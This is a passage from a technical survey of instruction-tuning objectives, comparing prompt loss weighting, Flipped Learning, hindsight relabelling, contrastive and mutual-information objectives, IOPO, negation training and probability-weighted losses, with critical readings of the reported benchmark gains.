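Huerta-Enochian and Ko reject OpenAI's explanation, because small prompt weights made the training loss less stable. They found that small weights kept the model closer to its pretrained state, while weights above about 0.1 reduced memorization of the training responses. Their claim that other ways of limiting overfitting can't replace a prompt weight depends on how one averages the test scores. They rescaled each test so that the lowest score became 0 and the highest 1, which magnifies small differences, and the prompt weight then scored clearly higher. On a plain average, the best alternative scored slightly higher, with 0.507 against 0.506 for the first Llama model and 0.541 against 0.537 for the second.

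Neither study used IFEval or another test of explicit requirements.

### The best of 35 weightings

Chatterjee and colleagues did include IFEval, in a much larger experiment. They set each of the two weights to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and left out (0, 0), which gave 35 combinations. They tried every combination with five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets (LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca and part of Tülu 2), producing 525 models. They then averaged each model's scores on IFEval, AlpacaEval, two tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU and BBH) and a test of conversation (MT-Bench).

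For each of the 15 pairs of base model and dataset, the best weighting beat the standard one. The mean relative gain was 6.55%, and the gains ranged from 0.45%, for a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on LIMA, to 20.25%, for Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca.

This comparison favors the new loss, because it sets the best of 35 scores against a single score. The researchers picked the best weighting using the same test scores they use to report the gain, and they mention no repeat runs with different random seeds. If all 35 weightings were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The standard loss scored 44 on average, so noise with a standard deviation of one point would produce an apparent gain of nearly 5%.

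Scores can differ by a full point for reasons other than training on the instruction. For Mistral-7B trained on Tülu 2, the best prompt weight was 0, so the best loss was the standard loss multiplied by a constant. The model still scored 64.7 with it, against 63.7 with the standard loss. The constant may have acted like a lower learning rate, or the difference may be noise.

Nine of the 15 gains are below 5%, and noise of this size could account for them. The other six are above 10%, and selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 53.2 to 64.0. But the researchers used a fixed learning rate for each model and did not tune it separately for the standard loss, so some of the large gains may be due to a badly tuned baseline.

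Chatterjee and colleagues then applied the next stage of training, DPO, to all 525 models, which provides a partial check. The mean gain was 8.0% when they chose the best weighting again using the scores after DPO, but 2.4% when they kept the weighting that had been best before it. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a developer could expect, though it isn't fully independent, because a model that scored well by luck before DPO may keep some of its advantage.

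They also report which weightings did best in each of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and test. Counts of how often each kind of weighting did best mean little unless we know how many of the 35 weightings are of that kind.

| Description of the weighting | Share of the 35 tested | Share of the 75 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight above 0 | 86% | 57% |
| Prompt weight from 0 to 0.6 | 66% | 81% |
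| Response weight from 0.4 to 1 | 69% | 73% |
| Response weight of 1 | 17% | 24% |

If winners were random, 86% of them would have a prompt weight above 0, so the observed 57% does not support the paper's view that ignoring the prompt is a mistake. Weightings that mask the prompt won three times as often as chance would predict. The paper also stresses that the standard loss did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairs, but if all 35 weightings were equally good, any one of them would have a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 attempts.

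For IFEval, the best weights averaged 0.48 for the prompt and 0.43 for the response. Random choices would average 0.51 for both, so these averages are no reason to prefer any particular setting. But the best response weight was 0 or 0.2 in nine of the 15 pairs, which means it averaged at least 0.77 in the other six. Only about five pairs would have weights that low by chance, so a low response weight may help with explicit requirements. On BBH, the best prompt weight averaged only 0.17, so heavy training on prompts probably harms reasoning.

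The three studies disagree about response length. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight was higher for datasets with longer responses, whereas the earlier work suggests the opposite. Their result is too weak to overturn the earlier findings, because the correlation of 0.5 comes from only three datasets, and with three untied pairs a rank correlation can only be ±0.5 or ±1.

Lower response weights also made models less sensitive to misspellings and rewording in the prompt. This is useful if the models still respond to changes that matter, but low sensitivity can also result from ignoring the prompt.

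### Training on the prompt alone

Chatterjee and colleagues also trained models with a response weight of 0, so that the loss covered only the prompts. This is the opposite of response tuning, in which Hewitt and colleagues trained only on the responses. The prompt-only models trained on Tülu 2, the largest dataset, beat their base models on every test except AlpacaEval. Those trained on the two smaller datasets improved mainly on IFEval.

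The training loss for these models never included a reference response, so they can't have learned from it which responses suit which instructions. They may still have learned something about answering from the prompts, since some instruction data include worked examples there. Because IFEval checks only the stated requirements, a model that stops rambling will also meet more word limits even if its answers are no better. The result is further evidence that base models already have much of the ability to follow instructions and that many kinds of training can bring it out.

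Chatterjee and colleagues suggest another explanation for why training on prompts helps. Standard tuning made the training prompts less probable than under the base model, and they suspect that this makes the model worse at understanding instructions. With the best weights, the prompts usually became more probable again. The experiments do not show that one change caused the other. Response tuning is also evidence against a strong version of the idea, because models trained that way followed most ordinary requests without any instructions in their training data.

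### Current practice

Most developers still seem to mask the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it on the grounds that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize prompts. Thinking Machines' *Chat SFT* recipe trains only on the assistant's turns. According to the *TRL documentation*, developers who use Hugging Face's popular training library must turn on a setting to train only on the assistant's messages, so some may be training on users' messages without having decided to.

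Independent tests of the newer claims are scarce. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of models that play a character in conversation, compared a loss on the whole text with a loss that masks everything except the final reply. It used the masked loss for all the fine-tuned models in its main experiments. *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares two kinds of reference answer to math problems in Bangla, used the same mask for both so that masking could not explain a difference in results.

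Training on the prompt may also help less with current data, because many responses now include long written-out reasoning. Both 2024 studies found the least benefit from it when responses were much longer than prompts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a starting mixture for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with examples averaging 266 tokens of context and 2,150 tokens of response.

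Diffusion language models are a partial exception to current practice. They fill in hidden tokens and can use the text on both sides of each gap, instead of writing from left to right. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that developers usually hide only response tokens during instruction tuning, so the model never practices recovering a prompt from its response. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with tokens hidden in both the instruction and the response. When iLLaDA fills in "French" in the small dog example, it may see "Le petit chien", so its loss can depend on whether the instruction and the response belong together. A left-to-right model has to predict "French" before seeing any of the response.

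## Can the objective reward a model for telling one instruction from another?

A loss on the instruction's words can't reward a match between instruction and response, but several other objectives can. They compare how likely a response is under different instructions, or how likely an instruction is after different responses. Most of them have raised test scores. But in the experiments that make it possible to check where the gain comes from, a good part of it comes from training data that pair similar prompts with different instructions. Ordinary objectives can use such data too.

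The decomposition from the first section shows why a comparison helps. For one response and two instructions, I and I′, the probability of the response without the instruction cancels, which leaves only the difference in mutual information:

log p(y | I, x) − log p(y | I′, x) = log [p(I | x, y) / p(I | x)] − log [p(I′ | x, y) / p(I′ | x)]

Suppose a model gives "Le petit chien" probability 0.4 after a request for French and 0.0001 after a request for German. The difference in log probability is log 4,000, or 8.29. A model that always translates into French gives the phrase probability 0.4 both times, so its difference is 0. An objective that rewards the difference therefore favors the model whose output depends on the instruction.

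### Guessing the instruction from the answer

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, reverse the usual prediction. They train a model to generate the instruction from the input and the correct answer. Their method, Flipped Learning, is for tasks with a list of possible answers, or labels, such as "yes" and "no". At test time the model tries each label and picks the one that makes the instruction most likely. For a label l, Bayes' rule gives

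p(l | I, x) = p(I | x, l) · p(l | x) / p(I | x)

The denominator is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ye and colleagues also assume that p(l | x), the probability of a label before the instruction is known, is the same for every label, which leaves only p(I | x, l). In terms of the decomposition, the method keeps the mutual information and drops the probability of the response without the instruction.

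The assumption is often false. When the instruction is redundant, the part that the method drops contains nearly all the information about which label is right.

This may be why training on likelihood alone failed. The model generated the instruction whether or not the label fitted the input, and Ye and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Every label in the training data is correct, so the model never learns what should follow a wrong one. Given a film review and the word "negative", it can easily guess the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" even if the reviewer loved the film.

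They therefore added an unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of the instruction after a randomly chosen wrong label l′:

−Σₜ log (1 − p(Iₜ | x, l′, I₁ … Iₜ₋₁))

After a wrong label, a token of the instruction contributes 2.30 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9, but only 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.1. With this addition, the probability of the instruction also indicates whether the label is correct.

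Ye and colleagues trained versions of T5 on 20 datasets and compared them with a standard model trained on the same data for the same number of steps. They tested the models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual and difficult tasks, and on 14 more common ones. The scores are averages, in percent.

| Model | Parameters | BIG-bench tasks | Common tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (standard objective, other training settings) | 3 billion | 42.6 | 46.2 |
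| Matched standard model | 3 billion | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| Predicts instruction and input from the label | 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.0 |
| Flipped Learning | 3 billion | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Flipped Learning | 11 billion | 55.2 | 59.2 |

Flipped Learning beat the matched model, which is the fair comparison, by 4.8 points on BIG-bench. It did better on 9 of the 14 tasks, but two tasks accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. One of the two seems to have only 32 questions, of which the standard model got 1 right and the flipped model 8. On the other 12 tasks, the average gain was 2 points. The lack of a matched model with 11 billion parameters matters because, at 3 billion, better training settings alone raised the standard objective's score on the common tasks by more than 6 points.

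Most of the improvement seems to come from handling unfamiliar labels. On textual entailment with the labels "yes" and "no", which were common in training, the standard model did slightly better. When Ye and colleagues tried 20 pairs of labels with the same meanings, such as "agree" and "disagree", the flipped model led by an average of 16 points. A standard model generates the label, so it can develop a habit of writing "yes" or "no", whereas a flipped model only reads the label. Handling unfamiliar labels helps on new tasks, but it is different from distinguishing instructions. The benchmarks measured accuracy on separate tasks and did not test whether a model changes its answer when the same input comes with a different instruction.

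Adding the unlikelihood loss to the standard model made it worse at classification and only slightly better at multiple-choice questions, so reversing the prediction matters.

Flipped Learning needs a set of wrong answers in training and a list of candidates at test time. It also has to separate the instruction from the input, which is difficult when a prompt mixes them. Chatbot developers have not adopted it, probably mainly because a chatbot has to write its response and a flipped model can only score responses that something else has proposed. The same Bayes step can define a reward for a model that writes its own responses.

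### Giving a failed response an instruction it satisfies

A response that breaks one instruction may follow another. If a model is asked for French and writes "Der kleine Hund", its answer would still suit a request for German. Hindsight relabelling turns such failures into training examples by replacing the instruction with one the response follows. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a robot arm's movement that misses its target can still be used as an example of how to reach the place where the arm ended up.

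*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied hindsight relabeling to language models. The model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a program checks the answers. When an answer is wrong, the program replaces the instruction with "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on all the instruction-answer pairs, and the cycle repeats.

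The main loss is the standard one, so it acts on both parts of the decomposition. The method changes the data so that the same question can appear with opposite instructions and different answers. A model that ignores the instruction can't fit both answers. The method requires a way to check answers, but the model never trains on a reference answer.

The researchers also added a contrastive loss, which compares each response's probability after its own prompt with its probability after the other prompts in the batch:

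−Σᵢ log [ p(yᵢ | Iᵢ, xᵢ) / Σₖ p(yᵢ | Iₖ, xₖ) ]

This should raise the mutual information between response and prompt. But the other prompts usually contain different questions, so the model can lower the loss by matching answers to questions without attending to the instructions. The team tested the method with several other parts removed one at a time, but did not test it without this loss, so the loss's contribution is unknown.

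They trained FLAN-T5-Large separately on each of 12 BIG-bench reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 27% before training, 56% after training only on the model's own correct answers, and 68% with relabelling. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers reached 64%. Relabelling's advantage over fine-tuning came from two tasks in which several people repeatedly swap objects, where it scored 61% and 43%, against 17% and 13% for fine-tuning. On the other ten, fine-tuning averaged 74% and relabelling 71%. These scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the model learned to give a wrong answer when told to.

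Two fixed instructions can't teach a model much about instructions in general. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses requests with several requirements and deletes the requirements that a response fails to meet. If a model answers "Translate to French, in capital letters: The small dog" with "Le petit chien", the method keeps the response as a failure for that request and also replays it as a success for "Translate to French: The small dog".

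Both versions then go into reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues show that the replayed part of their objective includes a preference between instructions. This preference raises the probability of the response under the shortened instruction and lowers it under the original. The two instructions differ only in the requirement missing from the shortened one, so the model can satisfy the preference only by responding to that requirement. This comparison is much more precise than one between unrelated prompts.

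The model writes six responses to each request, and the method normally replays two failures. Early in training, the method favors responses the model was uncertain about, and later it favors those that meet more of the requirements. The training set has 16,000 requests with more than five requirements each, and a program or a judge model must check every requirement. The paper reports better results than existing methods with less computation.

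Hindsight relabelling has also spread to robots and software agents, perhaps because it needs little change to existing training methods. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models that control robots, another model writes an instruction describing what the robot did in a failed attempt. The method then scores all the attempts in the group against this instruction. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabels agents' failed attempts and uses them to build a store of written advice. Relabelling increased the share of successful examples from a half to about two thirds, and the agents completed more tasks on every benchmark.

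### Paraphrases teach sameness

A model that follows instructions should also give the same answer when someone rewords the request. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for benchmark tasks. When models were given these instructions instead of wordings from the training data, average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.2% for an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model and from 44.1% to 38.5% for Alpaca-7B.

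On seven BIG-bench datasets, the same Flan-T5 model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task, though both instructions asked for the same output format. This supports the critics' view that a model can learn to produce answers without relying much on what the instruction means, at least for models from that period choosing among listed options.

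Sun and colleagues then had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the training data. They trained with the standard loss plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities under the original wording and under a paraphrase. The table gives accuracy on BIG-bench tasks with the students' instructions. A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors placed before the instruction, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

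| Further training on paraphrases | Flan-T5-3B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| All weights, standard loss | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| All weights, with the penalty | 43.1% | 42.8% |
| Soft prompt, standard loss | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| Soft prompt, with the penalty | 53.7% | 46.6% |

The penalty helped in every comparison, but the trained model outperformed the original only with a soft prompt. When training changed all the weights, the model still did worse than the original, but by less than it did without the penalty.

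The penalty pushes the difference between log p(y | I, x) and log p(y | I⁺, x) toward zero, where I⁺ is the paraphrase. In the decomposition, it equalizes the mutual information of the two wordings with each response, but it doesn't require that information to be high. The model that translates everything into French incurs no penalty, because its output is the same under any wording. Only the standard loss, which Sun and colleagues keep, trains it to distinguish an instruction to translate into French from one to translate into German.

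Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, include examples that the model should keep apart, but these don't teach it to distinguish instructions either. Their loss acts on the model's hidden representation, the internal vector at the last token, after the model has read the instruction, input and response. For example i, it is

−log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢⱼ⁻)/τ)) ]

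Here "sim" is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The positive example, h⁺, has a paraphrased instruction with the same input and response. The negative examples, h⁻, have the same instruction with different inputs and responses. A model could achieve a low loss while ignoring the instruction, because the input and response are enough to identify the positive example.

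Yan and colleagues first tried negatives from other tasks. The representations of these negatives were already so different that the loss fell quickly and robustness barely improved. Negatives with the same input but a subtly different instruction might have been harder to distinguish and more relevant, but the method does not use them.

"Contrastive Instruction Tuning" added a contrastive loss to the standard next-token loss and trained Alpaca on 25 datasets. The model was tested on familiar tasks with new instructions, some of which contained spelling errors, replaced words or random strings of characters. Its average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than after further training on the same data with only the standard loss. The paraphrases this method needs are easy to produce, since a model can write them or a program can swap instruction templates. But the gains are modest, and the added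 loss may help newer models less because they train on a wider range of instructions.

Training a model to discard information about the prompt has a similar weakness. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains vision-language models to keep what they need for the response and discard other details of the input. This made three models more robust to changes such as altered brightness or typing errors. But if an instruction is redundant in the training data, as in the film-review example above, this objective encourages the model to discard it.

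### One response, two instructions

Other objectives directly reward the difference an instruction makes. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, call theirs SAMI. A language model writes principles and their opposites, such as that a summary should be concise or long-winded. The model in training then responds to the same query under several sets of principles. If Iⱼ is one of n sets and yⱼ is the response written under it, the objective includes the average over j of

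log [ p(yⱼ | Iⱼ, x) / ((1/n) Σₖ p(yⱼ | Iₖ, x)) ]

The denominator is the response's average probability over all the sets of principles, which estimates how likely the response is when the principles are unknown. The expression therefore estimates the pointwise mutual information. The full objective also compares different responses under the same principles, which makes the estimate more stable. SAMI needs no reference responses or human preferences, but it assumes that the base model already has a weak connection between principles and behavior.

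GPT-4 judged which responses better followed the principles. After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B's responses beat the base model's in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness. Against Mistral's instruction-tuned version, the rates were 54% and 57%. In a test on summaries, the trained Llama-3-70B won up to 67% of comparisons with its base model on principles absent from training, almost the same as on principles used in training. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding a model for telling instructions apart can help it follow new ones, though the baseline in that test had no instruction tuning.

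Fränken and colleagues warn that too much optimization can produce "gibberish". This can happen because the score depends on how clearly a response reveals its instruction, not on whether it is sensible. With two instructions, a response with probability 0.4 under one and 0.0001 under the other scores about log 2, and so does a response with probabilities of one in a million and one in 10 billion. To limit the problem, they used only a few training steps in the early rounds, which kept the model close to where it started.

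Preference optimisation offers another way to make the comparison. DPO normally compares two responses to one instruction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, short for input-output preference optimisation, use two instructions that differ in some of their requirements, with a suitable response to each. Write

s(I, y) = β log [p(y | I, x) / p₀(y | I, x)]

where p₀ is the model before this training and β sets the scale. After some simplification, their loss is

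−log σ( [s(I₁, y₁) − s(I₁, y₂)] + [s(I₂, y₂) − s(I₂, y₁)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each bracket is an ordinary DPO comparison between two responses. The same four scores can also form two comparisons between instructions, s(I₁, y₁) − s(I₂, y₁) and s(I₂, y₂) − s(I₁, y₂). Making y₁ ten times as likely under both instructions leaves the loss unchanged, because the probability of the response without the instruction cancels. The loss therefore acts only on the mutual information.

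IOPO uses the same four scores as DPO on both pairs and differs only in how it combines them, so its loss can be low even when training has failed on one pair. Suppose the first bracket is 3 and the second is −1, so training has made the wrong response relatively more likely under the second instruction. IOPO's loss is 0.13, while the two separate DPO losses add up to 1.36.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned models and tested them on four benchmarks made up of requests with explicit requirements. The table gives the share of IFEval prompts for which a model met every requirement, and the plain average of all eight reported measures. "Paired instructions" means training on the same two instructions and two responses as IOPO.

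| Further training | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 58.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 52.3 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Paired instructions, comparing responses | 56.7 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| Paired instructions, comparing instructions | 55.1 | 64.6 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
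| IOPO | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

IOPO beat ordinary DPO on every measure, with its largest gains on IFEval. For Llama, instruction tuning and DPO both lowered the IFEval score, while IOPO raised it. But the method in the fourth row, which is essentially DPO on paired instructions, accounts for 6.4 of Llama's 6.7-point gain over ordinary DPO on IFEval and 4.0 of Qwen's 7.2. Once the data contained both instructions, comparing instructions did no better on average than comparing responses. Combining the comparisons added about 1.5 points on average. Some of that difference could be because adding the brackets together also changes how strongly each example affects the weights.

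IOPO needs carefully matched instructions, which the team produced automatically from a collection of about 119,000. It also uses four times as much memory as instruction tuning and twice as much as DPO, because the model must process every combination of instruction and response. A developer could get much of the benefit by training on the paired instructions with ordinary DPO. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) similarly puts the contrast into the data, training two recent models on 9,544 preference pairs in which two goals conflict and one has priority. Existing training sets lack this type of conflict.

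Losses that compare instructions fit search models more naturally than models that write text. Search models score how well passages match a query, and contrastive losses are already a common way to train them. *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* (2025) trains such models with losses that compare instructions.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

Adding "not" to an instruction changes very little of the text but rules out the usual answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built more than 100,000 negated examples from six benchmarks, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often each model repeated its original answer to questions it had answered correctly without the "not". The rate was 37% for Gemma 3-27B, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some repetitions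 may be reasonable guesses that the user mistyped, since few people ask such questions. But models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, as one would expect if a habit were overriding the instruction.

An analysis of the models' internal activity supports this. The word "not" weakened retrieval of the original answer and promoted a favored alternative, such as Paris. When the models failed, the same changes occurred but were too small to reverse their preference.

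Yoon and colleagues designed a training method, called ALiT, that enlarges the change. It works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the first token of the answer, the target is

target = logit(normal) + k [logit(negated) − logit(normal)]

The expression in brackets is the difference the negation makes. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, it equals the change in mutual information when the instruction changes. The method picks the smallest k, starting from 1, that puts another token ahead of the original answer by a required margin, which is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer.

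Suppose adding "not" to a question lowers Madrid's logit from 10 to 8 and raises Paris's from 6 to 7. Madrid still has the higher logit. Setting k = 2 doubles both changes, so the targets are 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. ALiT trains the model to match the target probabilities, with a penalty for changing its answers to normal questions. The method needs pairs of normal and negated questions, but nobody has to supply an alternative answer.

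The researchers compared ALiT with three existing objectives by training Gemma 3-12B on one of the benchmarks. The table gives results on the other five, in percent. "Same category" is the share of changed answers of the right type, such as a city. Diversity is lower when the model keeps giving the same answer.

| Training | Answer changed | Same category | Diversity | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
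| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

The unlikelihood loss and DPO taught the model to avoid the original answer, but nearly half of its new answers were of the wrong type. An unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of one answer without specifying a replacement. DPO specifies a preferred answer but scores it only relative to the rejected one, so the model can satisfy it mainly by making the rejected answer less likely.

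Multiplying the first two columns roughly estimates how often the model gave a different answer of the right type. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest, at about 86%, and ALiT scored about 83%. When the data contained negated questions, the standard objective was therefore enough for the model to learn negation and apply it to five other benchmarks.

The low diversity suggests that the fine-tuned model also learned to rely on a few stock answers. A model that always answers "Paris" will be wrong when asked which city is not the capital of France. When the original answer was also the model's most common answer to negated questions, the untrained model changed it 34% of the time and the fine-tuned model 19%. ALiT improved on the untrained model in these cases too.

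## Should every token of the response count equally?

Most of the objectives in the previous section need specially constructed data. A simpler change keeps the ordinary training examples and alters only how much each token of the response counts. The best-known version gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It has produced large gains on math problems, but these depend on what the base model has already learned and on the training data. It may also work poorly for unusual instructions, because the tokens they require are often unlikely.

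### How hard the loss pulls on each token

Suppose a model gives the reference token probability p. A training step with the standard loss, −log p, pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p and pushes every other token's logit down with a strength equal to that other token's probability. A reference token at p = 0.01 therefore gets an upward push of 0.99, about ten times the 0.10 it would get at p = 0.9. In the small dog example, the upward pushes are 0.375 for "Le" and 0.2 each for "petit" and "chien".

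Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

L = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here pₜ is short for p(yₜ | I, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the factor as a constant. If ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the model's weights, then ∇log p = ∇p / p, and the extra factor cancels the division:

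−p · ∇log p = −p · (∇p / p) = −∇p

Each training step is therefore equivalent to one that maximizes p instead of log p. Other researchers call this loss −p. The pull on the reference token's score becomes p(1 − p).

| Probability of the reference token | Pull with −log p | Pull with −p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
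| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Changing the loss from −log p to −p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, hardly changes the gradient on a likely token but almost eliminates it on a very unlikely one. Common optimizers rescale their updates, so the smaller total gradient matters less than each token's share of it. A token with probability 0.01 counts ten times as much as one with probability 0.9 under −log p, but only a ninth as much under −p.

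Replacing log loss with −p also changes which model is ideal. Suppose at some point 60% of the reference responses continue with one word and 40% with another. The log loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average of p is highest when the model gives the more common word a probability of 1 and never writes the other. The theoretical defence of next-token prediction therefore does not extend to −p.

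### An implicit reward of 1/p

Wu and colleagues arrived at their method by treating standard training as a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response y, earns a reward r(y), and changes its weights in the direction r(y) ∇log p(y). Suppose the reward is 1/p for writing exactly the reference response and 0 for anything else. The model writes the reference with probability p, so its average update is

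p · (1/p) · ∇log p = ∇log p

which is the update that the standard loss produces. Wu and colleagues argue that this implicit reward is badly designed. It becomes huge when the model considers the reference unlikely, and they blame it for unstable training and overfitting. Multiplying the loss by p changes the reward to 1 for every reference, much as RLVR gives the same reward to every correct answer.

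The equation is correct, but it does not imply that the updates are too large. A model that gives the reference response a probability of 0.01 would write it about once in 100 attempts and earn a reward of 100, so the average reward is 1. Standard training computes this average directly, without sampling, so the rare reward of 100 never occurs. The gradient on a token's score cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, however unlikely the token is.

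The derivation also concerns whole responses, whose probabilities are tiny. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the response has a probability of less than one in a billion. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the probability of the whole response, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8% on five math tests, compared with 15.9% before training. Weighting each token separately raised the average to 31.6%, although the theory doesn't directly support this version.

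An experiment in *Beyond Log Likelihood* by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) suggests a simpler explanation. They kept the standard loss but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. The remaining tokens still had implicit rewards that varied from 1 to 5, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on math tests was 38.2%, compared with 36.5% using −p as the loss and 22.7% using the standard loss on all tokens. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring very unlikely tokens, whether or not the update resembles reinforcement learning.

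### When lower weights help

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of math problems. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gave a higher average score than standard training for every model. It also did better at all four learning rates they tried with one of the models, so a badly tuned baseline probably doesn't explain the difference. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, standard training raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

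Li, Qiu and colleagues propose that the better loss depends on how capable the base model already is in the domain. They measured this roughly by the average probability that the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B as average test scores in percent.

| Training data | Average probability before training | Base model | −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
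| Math solutions | 0.80 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medical reasoning | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Instructions in seven low-resource languages | not reported | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Puzzles with words drawn in keyboard characters | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The problem is clearest on the puzzles with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to solve 35.2% of them with the standard loss and none with −p. When nearly every reference token is unlikely, −p gives the model almost nothing to learn from. In the languages experiment, the standard loss did better than −p in all seven languages for both models tested. With −p, the Llama model scored 2.5% in Telugu, below the base model's 5.0%.

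Li, Qiu and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that −p reduces errors faster when the model's predictions are already good, and that −log p reduces them faster when the predictions are uniform. The proof supports the general pattern but covers only the start of training.

Differences in sampling between the tests may exaggerate the pattern. The researchers used temperature 1 for math, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and temperature 0 for medicine and the puzzles, which always picks the most likely token. Because −p tends to concentrate probability on likely tokens, it should help more when answers are drawn at random. A developer might get some of the same gain by training with the standard loss and sampling at a lower temperature.

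The choice of math data matters as well. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two losses on three sets of solutions. The shortest solutions (426 tokens on average) came from NuminaMath. Qwen3-4B generated the other two sets, one by answering directly (1,337 tokens on average) and one with its reasoning mode on (9,062 tokens). The table gives average accuracy on five math tests, in percent.

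| Model | Short, −log p | Short, −p | Medium, −log p | Medium, −p | Long, −log p | Long, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

Training with −p works much better than the standard loss on short solutions, only slightly better on medium ones, and worse on long ones. Every model did best with the long solutions and the standard loss. Yu and colleagues note that long solutions contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a change of direction and are hard to predict. They suggest that −p fails to teach these transitions, including when to stop. After training on long solutions with −p, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer,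 compared with 14,000 after standard training. But both Qwen3 models wrote shorter answers with −p, so a failure to stop can't explain all of its disadvantage on long solutions.

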